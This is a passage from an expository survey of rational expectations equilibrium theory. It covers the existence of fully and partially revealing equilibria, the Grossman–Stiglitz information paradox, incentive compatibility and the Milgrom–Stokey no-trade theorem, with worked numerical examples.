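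A small push can't remove the point where a curve crosses itself in a plane, but it can in three dimensions. With two relative prices and one signal, some ties, where different signal values lead to the same prices, are therefore unavoidable. But these ties occur at isolated points, and a continuously distributed signal lands on one of them with probability zero, so traders can almost always infer the signal. This is presumably why Jordan (1982), in *The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case*, says that fully revealing equilibria exist generically whenever *m* < *k*.

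When the dimensions are equal, non-existence can survive small changes in the economy. Jordan and Radner (1982), in *Rational expectations in microeconomic models*, discuss this failure, and a continuous version of Kreps's economy reproduces it. Let trader 1 observe a number *s* between 0 and 1, and let

*a₁*(*s*) = 1 + *s* and *a₂*(*s*) = 2 − *s*².

At *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, the tastes are those of Kreps's two states. The full communication price is (3 + *s* − *s*²)/3, which rises from 1 at *s* = 0 to 1.083 at *s* = 0.5 and then falls back to 1 at *s* = 1. For example, the price is 1.053 at both *s* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.8, although trader 2's *a* is 1.96 at *s* = 0.2 and 1.36 at *s* = 0.8.

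This economy has no REE. If two signals led to the same price, trader 2 would spend the same amount at both, and the market could clear only if trader 1 also spent the same amount at both. But trader 1 spends 1 + *s*, which is different for every *s*, so any equilibrium price must reveal *s*. A price that reveals *s* must be the full communication price, but that price does not reveal *s*.

Small changes to the two functions don't create an equilibrium, as long as their slopes also change only slightly. Trader 1's spending still rises with *s*, and the full communication price still rises and then falls. All economies close enough to the original therefore lack an equilibrium, so non-existence holds on an open set.

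Now suppose the traders record *s* to two decimal places. There are then 101 possible signals, so Radner's argument applies, and almost any tiny change in tastes makes all 101 prices differ from one another. The economy then has a fully revealing equilibrium, though traders might have to distinguish 0.20 from 0.80 by the sixth decimal place of the price. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on how finely traders record the signal, which should hardly matter in a real market.

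### More signals than prices

If the joint signal has more dimensions than the price, no continuous price function can give every joint signal its own price, but a discontinuous one can. For example, alternating the digits of the signals 0.27 and 0.58 gives 0.2578, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both signals.

The price must also clear the market, which limits the choice of code, but the extra dimension leaves some freedom. Suppose trader 1 observes two numbers, and both traders' tastes depend on both. Then trader 1's *a* is constant along a curve of joint signals, while trader 2's *a* may vary along it. Choosing which of these joint signals share a price can change the average *a* that trader 2 infers, and so shift the price slightly. In the previous economy, each value of *a₁* came from only one signal, so there were no signals to combine.

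Jordan proves that a residual set of economies in this case has equilibria arbitrarily close to fully revealing. A residual set is one that contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Such sets are topologically large but can have measure zero. Jordan's "generic" is therefore weaker than Radner's, since an economy chosen at random could in principle fall outside the set with probability one.

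It is hard to believe that traders could use such price functions. A related problem occurs in the Grossman and Stiglitz model, where one price depends on both the information and the noisy supply. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, show that the model's standard linear equilibrium is the only one with a continuous price function. They also construct equilibria with discontinuous prices, in which the price can crash and a small price change can greatly alter uninformed traders' beliefs.

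Radner's theorem shows that Kreps's example is a coincidence in the setting Kreps used, but it does less to resolve non-existence in general. Asset markets usually have more pieces of private information than prices, and in that case the existence result may rely on price functions that nobody could interpret. When there are as many prices as pieces of private information, equilibria can fail to exist without any coincidence.

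De Castro, Pesce and Yannelis, in *A new approach to the rational expectations equilibrium*, change the definition so that an equilibrium exists in every economy. In one version, traders judge a plan by its worst outcome among the states they consider possible. In Kreps's economy, at a price of 1, trader 2 could accept 2 units of *x* in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2. This gives him a utility of 2.39 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and no affordable plan gives him more than 2 in state 2. But he would be just as satisfied with 1 unit in both states, which also gives him at least 2, so he has no reason to ask for the second unit in state 1. Somebody who knows the state would have to deliver it to him.

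### Equilibria that reveal only part

Full revelation would be less of a concern if partially revealing equilibria were also common. Economists usually produce them by adding noise, but several have done so without it. Ausubel (1990) models a competitive economy with such an equilibrium. Heifetz and Polemarchakis (1995), in *Partial Revelation with Rational Expectations*, construct equilibria in which no individual knows the state or what the others trade, a combination that they say earlier examples lacked. They also show that, roughly speaking, each price removes one dimension of uncertainty when the price function is smooth. For example, a trader who knows one of three continuous signals and sees one price is still uncertain in one dimension.

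*Trade and Revelation of Information* (Pietra and Siconolfi, 2008) studies a model in which some traders know everything and the rest know nothing beforehand. The uninformed traders learn from the others' trades as well as from prices. The paper proves that, for a generic set of economies, equilibria exist in which the uninformed traders still don't learn everything, if the signals have sufficiently more dimensions than the goods.

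Partial revelation can also arise when traders hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a trader thinks the probability that an asset pays 1 instead of 0 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges every trade by the least favourable value in that range. At a price of 0.5 he neither buys nor sells. If a signal moves his range to 0.42–0.62, he still does nothing, so his demand doesn't reveal the signal. The same is true if the numbers change slightly. Condie and Ganguli (2011), in *Ambiguity and Rational Expectations Equilibria*, prove that partially revealing equilibria exist and are robust when some traders have preferences of this type. In a companion paper, *Informational efficiency with ambiguous information* (2011), they prove that fully revealing equilibria exist for almost all beliefs under a related class of preferences. So even if full revelation is generic, there may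 also be robust equilibria with partial revelation.

In the preliminary paper *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) attributes partial revelation to ordinary risk aversion. In the model, an asset pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its net supply is zero, so one trader can hold it only if another owes it. There are three or more groups of traders. Each group *i* receives a continuous signal and infers from it a probability *μᵢ* that the asset will pay 1. The log-odds of a probability *μ* are ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)). Because the signals have independent errors, the log-odds given all the signals are the sum of the groups' log-odds.

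With constant absolute risk aversion *r*, demand is the log-odds of *μᵢ* minus the log-odds of the price, divided by *r*. If the groups are equally risk-averse and each uses only its own signal, the log-odds of the market-clearing price are the average of the groups' log-odds. The price therefore reveals their sum. With logarithmic utility and equal wealth, demand is proportional to *μᵢ* minus the price, so the price is the average of the probabilities themselves, and that average can hide information:

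| Groups' probabilities | Price with logarithmic utility | Probability given all signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These traders have not yet learned from the price. Breugem computes equilibria for three groups that do learn from it, and finds that the price still reveals only part of the traders' information when they have constant *relative* risk aversion, which includes logarithmic utility. He concludes that only constant absolute risk aversion leads to full revelation.

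That conclusion is too strong for the REE as defined here. Suppose the price always equals the probability given all the signals. Every trader then thinks the asset is worth exactly what it costs, and a risk-averse trader with no other risks to offset wants none of it. Total demand is zero and so is supply, so the market clears. Breugem uses this argument for constant absolute risk aversion, but it works for any risk-averse utility function. His economy therefore has a fully revealing equilibrium in addition to the partially revealing one he computes.

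## Who would pay for information that prices give away?

A fully revealing equilibrium requires some traders to have signals. But a drilling report costs money, and a trader who can infer its content from the share price has no reason to pay for it. If everybody reasons this way, nobody buys the report and the price has nothing to reveal.

### A price that averages the signals

Sanford Grossman published the standard example in 1976. *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations* (Qin and Hu, 2006) restates his model. Traders with constant risk aversion buy an asset with a fixed supply and an unknown payoff. Each receives a signal equal to the payoff plus his own normally distributed error. The errors all have the same variance, so the average signal contains everything the traders collectively know about the payoff. Grossman found a rational expectations equilibrium in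 which the price rises linearly with this average.

Suppose there are four traders with risk aversion 1 and four units of the asset. The payoff has mean 10 and variance 1, and each signal's error has variance 1. If *ȳ* is the average of the four signals, the expected payoff given all of them is (10 + 4*ȳ*)/5 = 2 + 0.8*ȳ*, and the remaining variance is 0.2. By the demand formula, each trader holds one unit if the price is 0.2 below the expected payoff, so the market clears at *P* = 1.8 + 0.8*ȳ*.

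If the signals are 9, 12, 11 and 12, their average is 11 and the price is 10.6. All four traders can infer the average from the price, so each expects a payoff of 10.8 and holds one unit. This includes the trader who received the 9, because the average already includes his signal and knowing it separately doesn't help him.

The signals cannot have reached the price through the traders' orders. A trader always expects a payoff 0.2 above the price (10.8 at a price of 10.6, 12.2 at a price of 12), so he orders one unit at every price, whatever his signal. Total demand is then four units at every price, and any price clears the market. Whoever sets the price at 10.6 must therefore have learned the average in some other way.

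Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, prove that a price can't reveal everything in this market if it depends on the signals only through the traders' demands. Suppose traders 1 and 2, who have signals 9 and 12, swap them. The average stays at 11 and the price stays at 10.6. Now suppose both have a 9. Trader 1 sees a 9 and a price of 10.6, as he did before the swap, so he demands the same amount. Trader 2 sees what he saw after the swap, so he also demands the same amount. The market therefore still clears at 10.6, although the average signal is now 10.25 and a fully revealing price would be 10.

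Grossman pointed out that if signals cost money, each trader would rather infer the average signal from the price than pay for his own. But if nobody has a signal, the price reveals nothing, and it seems worthwhile for somebody to buy one. He concluded that a competitive market with costly information and no noise has no equilibrium.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz model

Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this result by making the asset's supply per trader, *x*, random and unobserved. The asset pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Any trader can learn *θ* by paying a cost *c*, and a fraction *λ* of them do. Nobody can learn *ε*. The variables *θ*, *ε* and *x* are normal and independent, with variances σ*θ*², σ*ε*² and σ*x*², and all traders have risk aversion *r*.

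An informed trader expects a payoff of *θ* with remaining variance σ*ε*², so he demands (*θ* − *P*)/(*r*σ*ε*²). The same formula gives an uninformed trader's demand, *X*ᵤ(*P*), with the price as his only information. The market clears when

*λ*(*θ* − *P*)/(*r*σ*ε*²) + (1 − *λ*)*X*ᵤ(*P*) = *x*.

Pálvölgyi and Venter point out that this equation shows what the price reveals before one has solved for it. Multiplying by *r*σ*ε*²/*λ* and moving the terms that depend only on *P* to the right gives

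*θ* − (*r*σ*ε*²/*λ*)*x* = *P* − ((1 − *λ*)/*λ*) *r*σ*ε*² *X*ᵤ(*P*).

An uninformed trader sees *P* and knows how traders like himself respond to it, so he can calculate the right side and therefore the left. Writing *x̄* for the average supply, he learns

*w* = *θ* − (*r*σ*ε*²/*λ*)(*x* − *x̄*),

which is *θ* plus noise. The noise is smaller when more traders are informed, when they are less risk-averse and when less risk remains after they have learned *θ*, because in all these cases informed traders as a group respond more strongly to *θ*.

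Two ratios simplify the rest. Let *n* = σ*θ*²/σ*ε*², which measures how good the information is, and let *m* = (*r*σ*ε*²/*λ*)²σ*x*²/σ*θ*², the variance of the noise in *w* relative to the variance of *θ*. When *w* is one unit higher, an uninformed trader raises his estimate of the payoff by 1/(1 + *m*). The variance that remains for him is

Var[*u* | *w*] = σ*ε*² + σ*θ*² *m*/(1 + *m*) = σ*ε*² (1 + *m* + *nm*)/(1 + *m*).

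Putting his estimate and this variance back into the market-clearing equation gives a price that is linear in *w*, as the traders assumed.

What would a trader pay to know *θ*? If he expects a payoff *μ* with variance *v* and buys the best amount, his expected utility is −exp(−*rW₀* − (*μ* − *P*)²/(2*v*)). For an informed trader *μ* is *θ*, but he has to decide whether to pay before he sees it. Averaging his utility over the values of *θ* that are possible given *w* yields the uninformed trader's expected utility multiplied by two factors. One is exp(*rc*), because of the cost, and the other is √(σ*ε*²/Var[*u* | *w*]), because he knows more. Utility is negative here, so a product below 1 means that buying the information is better. The two choices are equally good when the product is exactly 1, or

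exp(2*rc*) = (1 + *m* + *nm*)/(1 + *m*).

If some traders buy and others don't, this condition must hold.

### Less noise, fewer buyers

Let *r* and all three variances be 1, and let the information cost *c* = 0.25. Then *n* is 1 and exp(2*rc*) is 1.649, so *m* = 0.649/0.351 = 1.85. With these numbers *m* equals 1/*λ*², so the share of informed traders, *λ*, is 0.74.

Suppose also that the average payoff is 10 and the average supply is one unit per trader. The price is then 9.77 if *θ* is 11 and supply is average. It is also 9.77 if *θ* is 10 and supply is 0.26 units per trader. Informed traders hold 1.23 units each in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Uninformed traders can't tell whether *θ* is high or supply is low, so they hold 0.35 units each in both cases.

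The table shows the highest cost at which buying the information is worthwhile, ln(Var[*u* | *w*]/σ*ε*²)/(2*r*), for different shares of informed traders.

| Supply variance | Nobody informed | 1% informed | 10% informed | 50% informed | All informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.203 |
| 0.01 | 0.347 | 0.344 | 0.203 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
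| 0 | 0.347 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the value of information falls to 0.25 when 74 percent of traders are informed. In the second row, it falls to 0.25 when only 7.4 percent are. If 74 percent still bought the information when the supply variance was 0.01, the price would reveal nearly all of it and it would be worth only 0.009. Fewer traders therefore buy it, which keeps the price as noisy as in the first row. The noise depends on the standard deviation of supply divided by *λ*, the share of informed traders. The standard deviation falls to a tenth of its first-row value, so *λ* must also fall to a tenth. In both rows, the price accounts for 35 percent of the variance of *θ*.

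As long as some traders buy the information and others don't, the amount of noise affects how many buy it but not how much the price reveals. How much the price reveals depends on the cost and quality of the information and on the traders' risk aversion. In this example, everybody buys the information once the supply variance rises above 1.85, and further noise then makes the price less informative.

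The last row has no equilibrium at a cost of 0.25. If nobody is informed, the information is worth 0.347, so somebody should buy it. If any positive share of traders is informed, the price reveals *θ* exactly. Each buyer is too small to affect the price, so he could stop paying and still learn *θ*. The information is then worth nothing to him, so no share of informed traders makes its value equal to 0.25. At a cost above 0.347 there is an equilibrium, in which nobody buys. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that a market without noise has no equilibrium exactly when exp(*rc*) < √(1 + *n*).

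Better information can also reduce the number of traders who buy it. With the total variance of the payoff fixed at 2, the supply variance at 1 and the cost of information at 0.25, 22 percent of traders buy when *θ*, the part of the payoff they learn, accounts for 40 percent of its variance. The share of buyers rises to 74 percent when *θ* accounts for 50 percent of the variance, but is only 39 percent when it accounts for 95 percent. Informed traders then face so little remaining risk that they trade large amounts, which reveals most of what they paid for. If *θ* is the whole payoff, no equilibrium exists at any cost of information, even with noise.

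Grossman and Stiglitz note that trade falls toward zero before the equilibrium disappears. As the noise shrinks, the share of informed traders falls, so informed and uninformed traders trade less with each other. A market with a fixed operating cost may therefore close before the noise reaches zero.

Grossman and Stiglitz also argue that new markets can destroy the equilibrium. Suppose traders can bet on whether the payoff will be above average. Traders know that the net supply of bets is zero, because every bet has two sides. Uninformed traders then see two prices that depend on two unknowns, *θ* and *x*, and under weak assumptions they can work out both. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets for every risk can't coexist with costly information. This conclusion depends on the new market having no noise of its own. If some people bet for reasons unrelated to the payoff, there are three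 unknowns and only two prices, so the information can keep some of its value.

### When every trader knows something different

Informed traders in the Grossman–Stiglitz model all learn the same *θ*, so the price passes on one fact but doesn't combine several. Martin Hellwig in 1980 and Diamond and Verrecchia in 1981 added noise to markets like Grossman's, where everybody has a different signal. In Diamond and Verrecchia's version, each trader starts with a random amount of the asset, known only to him. When he buys, the others can't tell whether he has good news or started with too little.

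The reciprocal of a variance is its precision. Let *h₀* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *q* the precision of each signal, *V* the variance of each trader's initial holding, and *T* the number of traders, all with risk aversion 1. The price then reveals the sum of *yₜ* − *xₜ*/*q* over all traders, where *yₜ* is trader *t*'s signal and *xₜ* his initial holding. Each trader can subtract his own part. What remains is the other traders' signals, each blurred by an initial holding, so each adds *q*²/(*q* + *V*) to his precision instead of *q*. In total he reaches

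*h₀* + *q* + (*T* − 1)*q*²/(*q* + *V*).

For four traders with *h₀* and *q* equal to 1, as in the example of Grossman's model, this gives:

| Variance of initial holdings | Precision each trader reaches | Extra units he orders at a given price if his signal is 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.97 | 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column shows how signals get into the price. When there is little noise, each trader hardly responds to his own signal, because he can learn almost everything from the price. But the random part of supply is so small that even these tiny responses show up in the price. With no noise, traders don't respond to their own signals at all, so the price cannot reflect them. Grossman's price is therefore the limit of these equilibria, but under Diamond and Verrecchia's definition it is not itself an equilibrium.

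When the price is noisy, a trader's own signal is still valuable to him even though the price reflects it, because he can give it full weight but must give less to the signals he infers from the price. Diamond and Verrecchia don't model the decision to buy signals, but they note that their equilibrium is consistent with traders choosing to buy them. Hellwig objected that Grossman's traders learn from the price while ignoring their own effect on it, an assumption that is more reasonable in a large market. Pálvölgyi and Venter describe a version of Hellwig's model with infinitely many traders. The errors in their signals average out, so the price would reveal the payoff if supply weren't random.

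Diamond and Verrecchia cite a 1981 study by William Schwert as evidence that prices aggregate information imperfectly. The study found that American share prices move when the government announces the consumer price index. Somebody in the market already knows each price in the index, so a market that aggregated information perfectly wouldn't react to the announcement. They admit that a model with noise is harder to refute, since it is compatible with almost any reaction. They also use random holdings to stand in for other motives to trade, such as life-cycle needs and individual tax circumstances.

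### One buyer in a finite market

In *The Existence of Informationally Efficient Markets When Individuals Are Rational*, Muendler (2004) argues that the paradox comes from assuming infinitely many traders. In a finite market without noise, the first investor to buy a signal reveals it to everybody. Muendler assumes that the investor foresees this and therefore compares a market in which nobody knows the signal with one in which everybody does.

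He may well prefer the first. Suppose Grossman's four traders start with money and buy the four units from outsiders. If *k* traders have signals, each of the four still ends up with one unit, and the remaining variance is 1/(1 + *k*). Qin and Hu's formulas give the following results.

| Traders with signals | Expected price | Each trader's gain from the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
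| 4 | 9.8 | 0.10 |

Traders bid more for the asset when they face less risk, and the higher price costs them more than the lower risk is worth. Qin and Hu conclude that nobody would take a signal even for free. An equilibrium therefore exists in which nobody has any information.

The traders could instead start with different amounts of the asset. Muendler shows that information still doesn't help them, for the normal distribution and many others. In the normal case, an investor's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between his initial holding and the average. An investor who starts with the average amount doesn't trade, so he neither gains nor loses. Buyers and sellers both lose because the news arrives before they have shared the risk, just as nobody can insure a house that is already on fire. Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971.

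Muendler's result changes when investors also choose how much to save. Suppose an investor has risk aversion 1 and starts with the average holding of one share. The signal has variance 1, and the safe asset pays no interest. Without the signal, the whole surprise affects his consumption next year. With it, he can spread the surprise evenly over this year and next, which is worth 0.25 to him. If the signal costs less than that, one investor buys it, and nobody else has a reason to because they learn it from the price.

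This is a valid counterexample to the claim that no equilibrium can exist, but it relies on strong assumptions. Good news makes all investors want to save less, which would normally change the interest rate. Muendler assumes that the stock is too small a part of the economy to affect the rate. The other investors must also be able to detect a single informed order. With one buyer among 1,000 traders and the numbers used earlier, the noise in *w* is 1,000 times as large as the variation in supply per trader. If supply is one unit per trader with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the noise already varies as much as *θ* does. Every investor close to the average would also prefer that someone else paid for the information.

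Muendler calls the outcome efficient because taking the signal away from its buyer would make him worse off. This is a weak standard. In Muendler's example of a single owner, one of three investors owns all three shares and the other numbers stay the same. The owner gains the equivalent of 0.25 from the signal, before paying for it, while the other two lose 0.5 each. He doesn't profit by trading on the signal, since he ends up with the average holding either way. He benefits only by using it to plan his own consumption. Grossman and Stiglitz's economic point therefore still holds, because nobody can profit by trading on information that the price fully reveals.

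### Other prices and other distributions

Adding noise doesn't rule out almost fully revealing prices either. Market clearing implies that the price reveals *w*, but it could reveal more. In the earlier example, a *θ* of 11 with average supply gives the same *w* as a *θ* of 10 with scarce supply. In Pálvölgyi and Venter's discontinuous equilibria, two such cases can have different prices. At the higher price, uninformed traders know that the news is good and supply is large, so they buy more, and their demand supports the higher price. At the lower price, they know that the news is bad and supply is small, so they buy less.

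These equilibria divide the combinations of signal and supply into two regions, and the price reveals which region the actual combination is in. Pálvölgyi and Venter then divide the combinations into infinitely many narrow strips. As the strips get narrower, uninformed traders can infer the signal more precisely, and in the limit the signal loses its value. The paradox returns even though supply is random.

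Pálvölgyi and Venter defend their equilibria as realistic, partly because a price rise can predict further gains, but it is hard to see how a market would reach them. For a given *w*, the gap between demand and supply at each price is the same whatever the combination of signal and supply. In the two-region equilibrium, both the higher and the lower price therefore clear the market in both cases, and whoever sets the price needs some other basis for choosing between them. The linear equilibrium doesn't require this choice, so it is the more plausible prediction.

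Breon-Drish (2015), in *On Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Class of Noisy Rational Expectations Models*, drops the assumption that payoffs and supply are jointly normal, proves that an equilibrium still exists, and characterises its price function. Pálvölgyi and Venter explain that uniqueness arguments of this kind require informed demand to be the difference between a term that depends on the signal and a term that depends on the price.

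For the earlier asset that pays 1 or 0, demand with constant absolute risk aversion depends on a difference of log-odds. Market clearing then implies that the price reveals the informed traders' log-odds minus (*r*/*λ*)*x*, which is again a signal plus noise. Uninformed traders no longer respond to it linearly, so the price function can be curved. Without noise, the price reveals the log-odds exactly, and the same paradox arises.

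### Can information keep its value without noise?

Another solution is to assume different risk preferences for the traders. Gale and Stiglitz (1989), in *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*, study farmers who each know their own crop and trade futures before the harvest goes on sale at a price that depends on the total crop. The futures price can reveal this total only if moving a ton from one farmer to another leaves it unchanged, so every farmer must sell the same number of extra futures for each extra ton. Gale and Stiglitz prove that this holds in general only if all farmers have constant absolute risk aversion, or all have constant relative risk aversion with the same coefficient.

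The traders in Breugem's partially revealing equilibrium also have the same coefficient of relative risk aversion. The two results don't conflict, because his traders have separate signals about a single event, not crops that add up to a total. He uses the equilibrium to argue that information can be worth buying even when there is no noise.

In one of his computed examples, two groups have favourable signals and a third has an equally strong unfavourable one. Together, the signals imply a probability of 0.881 that the asset will pay, but the price is only 0.794. After seeing the price, the third group raises its estimate from 0.119 to 0.667 but remains more pessimistic than the others and trades with them. Since the groups still disagree, each group's signal affects how it trades, and Breugem concludes that traders would pay for signals if they were cheap enough.

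In the fully revealing equilibrium of the same economy, the signals are worth nothing. Breugem chooses the partially revealing equilibrium because his computation reaches it when started from traders who ignore the price, and because he argues that markets with noise approach it as the noise vanishes. The second reason would be stronger, but his proof assumes that equilibria with a little noise exist, are unique and change continuously as the noise goes to zero, and he leaves verifying this to later work.

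*Revealing information – or not – in a social network of traders* (2026) finds that informed traders in its model sometimes gain by sharing what they know with others. If they couldn't share, the price in this model would always reveal their information.

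## Do traders stand by their trades after seeing the price?

So far, every trader has taken the price function as given. By the definition of an REE, he then has no reason to change his trade after seeing the price. (Posterior implementability is a similar requirement for mechanisms, that each player's message remain optimal after he sees the others' messages.) But an REE may not be incentive compatible, meaning that a trader might misreport his signal if his report moved the price.

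A small change to the economy with aligned tastes shows the difference between the two. Trader 1 now starts with 2 units of *x* and trader 2 with 1 unit, instead of 1.5 each. Tastes and total supply stay the same, so the REE prices are still 0.667 in state 1 and 1.333 in state 2. Both traders still end up with 1.5 units, but trader 1 now sells half a unit to trader 2.

Neither trader wants a different trade at these prices. But in state 1, trader 1 receives 0.333 units of *y* for his half unit of *x*, and he would receive 0.667 if he submitted his demand schedule for state 2, because trader 2 would then think it was state 2. Trader 1 would still hold 1.5 units of *x*, while trader 2 would be 0.26 units of *y* worse off than without trade. The price therefore reveals the state only if trader 1 submits his true demand schedule.

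Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005), in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, give an example in which the private information concerns what the traders own. Trader 2 has one unit of the first good and either 7 or 10 of the second. In the state where he has 10, the only REE gives him a utility of 4.85. If he claims to have 7, trader 1 accepts a smaller share of the second good, and trader 2's utility rises to 5.29. The example is a weaker case against the REE because neither trader's tastes depend on the state. Trader 2 gains by holding back three units, which a large seller might do even if everyone knew what he owned.

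### When one report hardly matters

Suppose three sellers know the state instead of one, and the price follows the majority of their reports. Then no seller can change the price by lying alone. Postlewaite and Schmeidler called such information *nonexclusive*, meaning that any one trader's signal can be left out without making the state harder to predict from the others'. But the three sellers could still agree to lie together, so Glycopantis and colleagues require that no group of traders can gain by misreporting.

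Usually each trader knows something that the others don't. McLean and Postlewaite (1999), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, begin with three sellers who each own one unit of a good. In state 1 it is worth 20 to a seller and 23 to a buyer, and in state 2 it is worth 4 and 7. The states are equally likely. Each seller's signal is right with probability *q*, independently of the others' given the state. The majority of the reports decides which state everybody acts on, and each seller's payment depends on that state and on his own report:

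| | Majority reports state 1 | Majority reports state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He reported state 1 | 22 | 5 |
| He reported state 2 | 21 | 6 |

A seller in the minority loses 1. Consider a seller whose signal points to state 2 but who thinks of reporting state 1. With probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), the other two sellers disagree, so his lie decides the vote and raises his payment from 6 to 22. With probability *q*(1 − *q*), both others report state 1 and the lie earns him 1. Otherwise both report state 2 and it costs him 1. His expected gain from lying is

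32*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *q*) − (1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*)) = 36*q*(1 − *q*) − 1,

which is negative only if *q* is above 0.971. With more sellers, a single report decides the vote less often. If *q* is 0.8, the same payments make truthful reporting optimal with eleven sellers but not with nine.

Even with eleven voters, the vote splits 6 to 5 about 5 percent of the time. The majority is then right only 80 percent of the time, and either the buyers or the sellers would do better not to trade at these payments. McLean and Postlewaite's general construction handles such cases by leaving all traders with their own goods when the evidence is unclear.

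They define a trader's *informational size* as the smallest number ε such that, whatever his signal and whatever false report he makes, the lie has at most probability ε of changing the estimated probabilities of the states by more than ε in total. With *q* = 0.8, each seller's informational size is 0.37 when there are three sellers and 0.12 when there are eleven. With three sellers and *q* = 0.98, it is only 0.04, although each is almost certain of the state. A well-informed trader can be informationally small because the others know nearly as much without him.

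McLean and Postlewaite start from an allocation that is efficient and benefits everybody when the state is known. They prove that an incentive compatible allocation comes close to it if the traders' informational sizes are small enough and pooling all signals leaves little enough uncertainty about the state. Both quantities must be small relative to how much a trader's signal changes his own beliefs. Otherwise penalties for being in the minority wouldn't work, because a seller who learned nothing from his signal would be as likely to end up in the minority by telling the truth as by lying. A more general theorem allows substantial remaining uncertainty, as long as a single report is unlikely to change the pooled estimate much.

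Large economies satisfy these conditions if each new copy of a trader receives his own signal, independent of the others given the state. Two earlier results reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. Palfrey and Srivastava (1986) assume that, as the economy grows, somebody else eventually has the same information as any given trader. In Gul and Postlewaite (1992), a trader's information affects tastes only in his own copy of the economy, so its effect on total demand shrinks as the copies multiply. Their model requires each trader's utility to depend on his own signal, which excludes an asset worth the same to everybody. McLean and Postlewaite cover that case but exclude signals that affect utility directly.

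McLean and Postlewaite's theorem shows that a suitable allocation with penalties exists, but leaves open whether a market would produce it. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* (McLean, Peck and Postlewaite, 2004) describes a market that does. Each producer makes one widget and chooses its type, 1 or 2. Consumers value type 1 at 25 in state 1 and type 2 at 10 in state 2, and the other type is worthless in each state. The states are equally likely, and each producer's signal of the state is right with probability 0.8. If all producers make the type that matches their signal, consumers can infer the signals from the mix of widgets on sale, and each type sells for its expected value.

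A single producer would not follow a signal that points to state 2. A type 2 widget would sell for 8, but if he made type 1, consumers would conclude that his signal pointed to state 1 and pay 20. With very many producers, one widget hardly affects what consumers believe, so he expects 5 for type 1 and 8 for type 2 and follows his signal. Six producers are too few, because deviating brings in 8.42 on average, but with seven it brings in only 7.58.

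Having many producers doesn't always help, though. If signals are right with probability 0.6, a producer whose signal points to state 2 expects 10 for type 1 and 6 for type 2 even in a huge market, so he ignores his signal. The revealing outcome is also not quite an REE, because producers must choose before they see the price, and a fifth of them make the wrong type.

Zame contrasts markets like these with George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which each seller alone knows the quality of his own car. A seller's lie is certain to change what buyers believe about his car, however many other sellers there are. Traders' tastes also matter. In *Strategic Foundations of Efficient Rational Expectations*, Barelli, Govindan and Wilson study a model with infinitely many traders. They find that a class of market mechanisms that includes auctions matches the REE only if the efficient allocation is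 monotonic, which limits how much the traders can differ.

### Why new information may produce no trade

A trader who suspects that others are exploiting private information can refuse to trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) show that under certain conditions every trader refuses.

In their example, two people consider a bet. Trader 1 wins a dollar from trader 2 in state 1 and loses a dollar to him in state 2. A clue numbered from 1 to 5 is statistically related to the state, and each trader knows only roughly which clue it is:

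| Clue | Probability of this clue and state 1 | Probability of this clue and state 2 | Trader 1 knows it is | Trader 2 knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the clue is 3, trader 1 thinks state 1 has a probability of two thirds, while trader 2 thinks state 2 has that probability, so both want to bet. Each can even work out that the other will want to bet.

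But if the clue were 1, trader 2 would know it and refuse, because state 1 would then be 80 percent likely. So if trader 1 knows that the clue is 1 or 2, he can infer from trader 2's acceptance that it is 2. State 2 is then 75 percent likely, and trader 1 should refuse. Likewise, trader 1 would refuse at clue 5, so trader 2 should refuse whenever he knows that the clue is 4 or 5. When the clue is 3, trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4, and that trader 2 would refuse at 4. If trader 2 accepts, the clue must be 3, and both states are equally likely. The bet then has an expected value of zero, so even slightly risk-averse traders turn it down.

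The general theorem has four main premises:

- The initial allocation is efficient. Before the news, no contract that depends only on payoff-relevant events (those that affect tastes or endowments) could make one trader better off without harming another. This is the case if the traders have already traded in complete markets.
- No trader likes risk.
- Beliefs are *concordant*, which means that all traders agree on how likely each signal is given each payoff-relevant event. They may disagree about how likely the events themselves are.
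- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everybody. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between making the trade and not trading. If all traders strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

To prove this, Milgrom and Stokey turn the trade into a contract that the traders could have signed before the news. Suppose it is common knowledge that everybody accepts the trade, and at least one trader strictly prefers it. Let *R* be the smallest set of circumstances that the traders commonly know to include the actual ones. Everywhere in *R*, each trader expects the trade to leave him at least as well off. The contract is to make the trade if *R* occurs and do nothing otherwise. Averaged over everything a trader might learn, it leaves no trader worse off and at least one better off.

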